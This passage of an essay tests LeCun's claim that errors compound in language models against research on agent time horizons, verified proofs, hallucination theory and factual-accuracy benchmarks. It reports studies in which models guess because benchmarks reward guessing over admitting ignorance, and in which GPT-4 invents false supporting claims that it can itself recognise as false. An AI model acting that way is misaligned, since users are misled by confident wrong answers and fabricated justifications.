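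Across 77 models that can run with reasoning on or off, the median change in the counting limit from turning reasoning on was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. Dai and Fan's explanation is that when all the items look the same, a model can't tie a note such as "30 so far" to a place in the string. Three models did much better on long tasks that let them write down a running value and find it again. Dai and Fan call any link between a model's counting limit and its ability to do long projects a hypothesis.

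### The half-life of an AI agent

The closest match to LeCun's formula came from agents doing software work. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled human would take to do it. A system's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's early results fitted a constant chance of failure per minute of task length. Under this model, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length, and the time horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds 50% of the time on a one-day task would succeed 25% of the time on a two-day task.

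Ord tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, which had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes. If its failure rate were constant, it should have succeeded 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks. METR's estimate of the task length for 80% success was 15 minutes, which is within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

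Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had fitted the same kind of data with a more flexible curve,

P(success) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

where t is the length of the task, T is the time horizon, and k describes how the failure rate changes. A k of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower k means that the rate falls as the task goes on. Every model had a k clearly below 1, typically about 0.6. For humans it was about 0.37.

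| Length of task | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the time horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the time horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the time horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the time horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents therefore do far better on very long tasks than a constant failure rate implies, and worse on short ones. The curve is least certain at high success rates. METR's own curve fits slightly better, but the two curves' estimates of how long a task agents can complete 99% of the time differ by a factor of 20.

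A falling rate doesn't prove that agents become more careful as they work. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, even if the rate were constant within each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows that tasks of similar length differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-5, which had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that were between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If every task had a 50% chance of success in each run, all six runs would succeed on fewer than 2% of tasks.

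### Rising time horizons

LeCun's pessimism depends on e staying too high for the lengths people want, but time horizons have grown quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, report that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, compared with the seven months METR had found for 2019 to 2025.

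If failures came at a constant rate, a 59-minute horizon would mean a 1.2% risk of failure for each minute of human work, and a 27-hour horizon would mean 0.04%. The chance of completing an eight-hour task would have risen from 0.4% to 81%. Doubling the horizon every 3.6 months cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten each year.

The trend is better established than the exact horizons. Early in the year, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that uncertainty about human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

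Real work is also messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published on work inside their companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The research group Epoch AI found the recent speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. So the failure rate has fallen fast on well-defined software tasks, but it may not have fallen as fast elsewhere.

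None of these figures is an error rate per token. The hours METR reports are how long a task takes a person, and agents usually finish several times faster, partly because they take fewer actions. A model could double its time horizon by making fewer errors per token, by correcting more of them, or by needing fewer tokens. In METR's tests, the agent can also use software tools to run its code and see error messages, and LeCun's formula leaves out this kind of feedback.

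Very long tasks may not be long chains of dependent steps. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, argues that much human work is like this. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide, because each action depends on everything before it, but a team can break a month-long project into parts. If agents can do the same, they need to be reliable only for the length of one part. Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

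### A proof with no errors

Mathematical proofs are a severe test of the argument. In early November 2026, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The theorem limits how much faster a quantum computer can be than a classical one at answering yes-or-no questions about most random inputs. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that the system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, Scott Aaronson (2026), one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, writes that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it.

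Lean is a verifier, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved, so the finished proof is correct throughout. The system almost certainly made errors on the way, since a single stream of text at 50 tokens per second would reach more than eight million tokens in two days. Those errors did no lasting harm because they did not end up in the proof.

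A verifier can greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs to write a long proof. Suppose a proof needs 100,000 tokens and the error rate per token, e, is 0.01%. A model that writes the whole proof in one go gets it entirely right about once in 22,000 attempts. If the model instead writes the proof as 100 lemmas of 1,000 tokens each, and rewrites any lemma the verifier rejects, each attempt at a lemma succeeds about 90% of the time. The model then needs about 111 lemma attempts in total. At the same error rate per token, the work grows roughly in proportion to the proof's length with the verifier, while the number of attempts grows exponentially without it.

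The calculation assumes that each attempt's chance of success is independent of earlier failures. If the model gets the same lemma wrong every time, as o4-mini did with its hard moves, the verifier will reject every attempt, and the model will need a different approach.

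## Does the argument explain hallucination, and are hallucination rates falling?

LeCun told Fridman that language models hallucinate because their errors compound. But models also hallucinate in answers far too short for errors to compound. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply with just a day and a month, and only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

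If a date takes five tokens and the per-token error rate e is 0.1%, LeCun's formula gives a 99.5% chance that the answer is right. A blind guess at a birthday is right one time in 365, which corresponds to an e of about 69% over five tokens. So e must vary widely between questions, depending on what the model has learned about the subject. This variation fits LeCun's separate point about the long tail of prompts much better than his formula.

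### Facts that the training data barely covers

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, trace hallucination to two stages of training. The first, pretraining, produces a "base model" that has learned to predict a very large collection of text. They prove that a base model can be expected to produce false statements even if all of that text is true.

The proof rests on a comparison between producing valid statements and recognising them. Take a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, and label a statement valid if the base model gives it a probability above a threshold of 1/E, where E is the number of possible wrong answers. The model's own error rate then satisfies

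error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid answers, and δ is the gap between how often the model produces answers above the threshold and how often the training text contains them.

For birthdays V/E is tiny, since there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". Birthdays follow no pattern, so if the training data never mentions the people in question, the classifier misclassifies about 50% of the statements. The model's error rate must then be close to 100%, unless δ is large. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

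A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. This doesn't violate the bound, because the training text states birthdays and the model never does, which makes the model's δ very large.

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how many such gaps there are. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, they expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. A model can memorise a fact it has seen once, but the facts seen once are used to estimate how many it has not seen, by a statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the examples in a sample appear only once, roughly a fifth of further examples will be new. The exact theorem subtracts δ and some small corrections, which for 100 million training examples come to about two percentage points.

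This explanation doesn't depend on models writing one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also speak one word at a time. LeCun's proposed redesign would face the same gaps in its training data. No architecture can work out a birthday that the data never mentioned, so his system would also have to guess, look it up or decline to answer.

### Rewards for guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further to be useful and truthful, and this could teach it to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage that. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

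Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If t is 90%, the deduction is nine points. A model that is 80% sure would lose one point on average by answering (0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1), so it would score better by abstaining. This is an argument about incentives, and they did not train models with and without the penalty to measure its effect.

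They hold that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates and could print its answers one token at a time, but it leaves nearly every question unanswered. Other theorists have argued that hallucination is unavoidable because some functions are not computable by any program. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts that result but disputes its practical importance on theoretical grounds.

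A model can make fewer errors by declining to answer more questions. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a companion article to the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's older reasoning model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. It also got slightly fewer right, 22% against 24%. Of the questions each model answered, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 46% right and o4-mini 24%.

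### False statements that support earlier ones

Gaps in knowledge don't explain every hallucination. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model can generate a false claim to support a wrong answer it has already given, even though it can identify the claim as false.

"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT on three sets of 500 yes/no questions that a model can't reliably answer in a single step. In the first set, the models had to say whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. In the second, they had to say whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and in the third, whether a traveller could get from one city to another using a list of 12 flights. Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, so they gave an answer before doing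 any working. GPT-4 was right on only 16.6% of the questions and ChatGPT on 39.9%.

The models then made false claims to support their wrong answers. For instance, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 was not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9,685. When Zhang and colleagues asked in a new session whether 13 divides 9,677, GPT-4 answered that it does not. Across the three sets, GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false supporting claims as false, and ChatGPT identified 67% of its own.

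The accuracy figures may partly reflect a model's bias toward one answer, because every question in a set had the same correct answer. All the numbers were prime, for example, so a model that tends to answer "no" would fail almost the whole set. The recognition rates are more informative because they show that an earlier token can cause a later false statement, as in the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured in running totals.

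This supports part of LeCun's argument, since the model has trouble recovering after a mistake. It doesn't support the formula, because the model went wrong at the first token and the invented factors followed from that mistake rather than being further independent errors. Models also did better when they wrote more text before answering. When Zhang and colleagues told them to think step by step, their error rates were zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the primes and at most 30% on the flights. In about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still failed, it made false claims that it could recognise as false.

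### Accuracy by position in a long answer

In LeCun's formula, errors can compound without making the later parts of a long answer less accurate than the earlier parts. If each claim has the same independent risk of being wrong, the tenth claim is as likely to be true as the first, and only the chance that all ten are true falls. For individual claims to become less accurate, there must be some further cause, such as earlier errors leading to later ones.

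Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found that GPT-4o's answers became less accurate as they got longer, and tested three possible causes. They asked it for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words, and used an automatic checker to compare each claim with Wikipedia and Google results. The share of correct claims fell from 94.5% in the shortest biographies to 90.5% in the longest. For descriptions of things other than people, such as viruses, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. The checker agreed with human annotators 89% of the time, so its error rate is larger than these declines, but it could produce them only if it rose with length.

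To test whether errors spread, they made the first sentence of each biography false and had GPT-4o continue from there. The second sentence was only half a percentage point less accurate than in the unaltered version, and all the text after the first sentence, taken together, was slightly more accurate. A false fact made the next fact a little more likely to be false, but the effect was gone by the fact after that.

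A longer context did not lower accuracy either. A 200-word section on a person's career was about 92.5% accurate whether it followed 100 words on their early life or 400. Accuracy did fall when GPT-4o had to write more on one subject. Two 200-word sections on different subjects were 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate than 400 words on either subject alone. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses its best-known facts first and then runs out of them. This explanation is close to Kalai's, because a longer biography has to draw on lesser-known facts.

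GPT-4o's biographies were far more accurate than they would be if errors were irreversible. About 2.9% of the facts in their first sentences were false, and about 60 facts followed in each biography. If every fact carried that risk, and one false fact made all later ones false, about 46% of those 60 would be correct. The measured figure was 91%. However, if 9% of 60 facts are false and the errors are independent, only about one biography in 300 contains no error. The true share is probably higher, because errors are likely to cluster on obscure people, but LeCun's warning about long answers still matters to a reader who needs every fact to be right.

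The decline was much steeper in a test of smaller models. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested 16 models of 1 to 12 billion parameters on 600 prompts, each asking for five facts about one topic. The models got the first fact right 51.3% of the time and the fifth 30.1%. The paper describes the decline as strictly linear, at about five percentage points per fact, but five data points are too few to distinguish a straight line from an exponential curve. Between the same endpoints, a straight line would give 40.7% for the third fact and an exponential curve 39.3%.

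ul Islam and colleagues also found that right and wrong answers came in runs. Accuracy was 24% after three wrong answers in a row, and 57% after four right ones. They read this as errors feeding on themselves. Another explanation is that half of their topics came from the most-viewed pages on Wikipedia and half from the least-viewed. Three wrong answers in a row are a sign that the topic is obscure, so the next answer is likely to be wrong too, even if no error causes another. Zhao's altered first sentences are a better test of cause, though on a different and larger model. The models also tended to fail on the same facts when asked about them one at a time, which points to missing knowledge.

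A model writing a summary has the source document in its input, so it can't run out of facts. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, divided long summaries into fifths and scored how well the source document supported each part, from 0 to 1. The table shows their scores averaged across Wikipedia articles of eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens.

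| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Llama's summaries got worse towards the end, with the largest drop in the last fifth, whereas an exponential decline would be steepest at the start. Mistral also writes one token at a time, but its summaries did not get worse. The paper links the difference to attention, which is how a model weighs earlier text when choosing the next token, though this is only a correlation in a few models. In its last sentence, Llama gave far more weight to its own summary than it had earlier, while Mistral's attention hardly changed. In a separate test, having Llama summarise the document in chunks and then merge the results raised the score of the last fifth from 0.64 to 0.75.

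### Current rates

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions, in November 2025. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. At launch, the best models scored slightly above zero. Artificial Analysis reported that the best net score had reached 33 by April 2026 and 44 by the autumn, on the same version of the test.

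A model can raise its net score by answering more questions correctly or by guessing less, so the table separates correct, wrong and unanswered questions. These shares are calculated from the published scores. The last two rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised test that dropped questions that had become too easy, so they aren't comparable with the rows from the first version. Partial answers count as unanswered, and rows may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

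| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (most accurate in April 2026) | 1 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (most accurate in autumn 2026) | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Between April and the autumn, the most accurate model's right answers increased and its wrong answers decreased. Abstention explains only a small part of this change, so the leading model's factual knowledge also improved. Gemini 4 Carbon achieved the best net score on the revised test in a different way, leaving more than a third of the questions unanswered.

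Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. It is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and works out at about 69% for Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model. So when Claude Fable 5.1 doesn't give the right answer, it still usually gives a wrong one instead of declining. The rate means little without the model's accuracy. On the first version of the test, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably declined nearly every question it couldn't answer correctly.

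The same trade-off appears in multilingual questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web page that reproduces results from Anthropic's April report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model answered 12.1% of questions incorrectly, the lowest rate of the models compared. The model said it was unsure on 55.2% of questions and answered about a third correctly.

Newer models don't always do better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, reports that the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 when asked factual questions without access to outside sources. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. By contrast, Anthropic reported in June that Claude Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" on hallucination compared with Sonnet 4.6.

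The error rate of OpenAI's models rose for one release and then fell below its earlier level. On prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations, 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were wrong, then 1.5% of GPT-5.1 Thinking's and 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's, according to the news site AIgazine, which took the figures from OpenAI's system card. The share of answers with at least one major error was higher, at 7.3%, 8.8% and 5.8% respectively.

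These gains only partly contradict LeCun's statement that autoregressive models "cannot be made factual". He had granted that training can reduce e, and no broadly useful model has an error rate of zero. But wrong answers have become much rarer without the redesign he called for, partly because models sometimes answer "I don't know", which his argument overlooks. That short answer belongs to the tree of correct answers, so a model that writes one token at a time can choose it to avoid a false statement. To do so without declining questions it could have answered, the model has to estimate whether it can answer correctly, and Fable 5.1's wrong answers show that even a leading model often gets this estimate wrong or guesses anyway.
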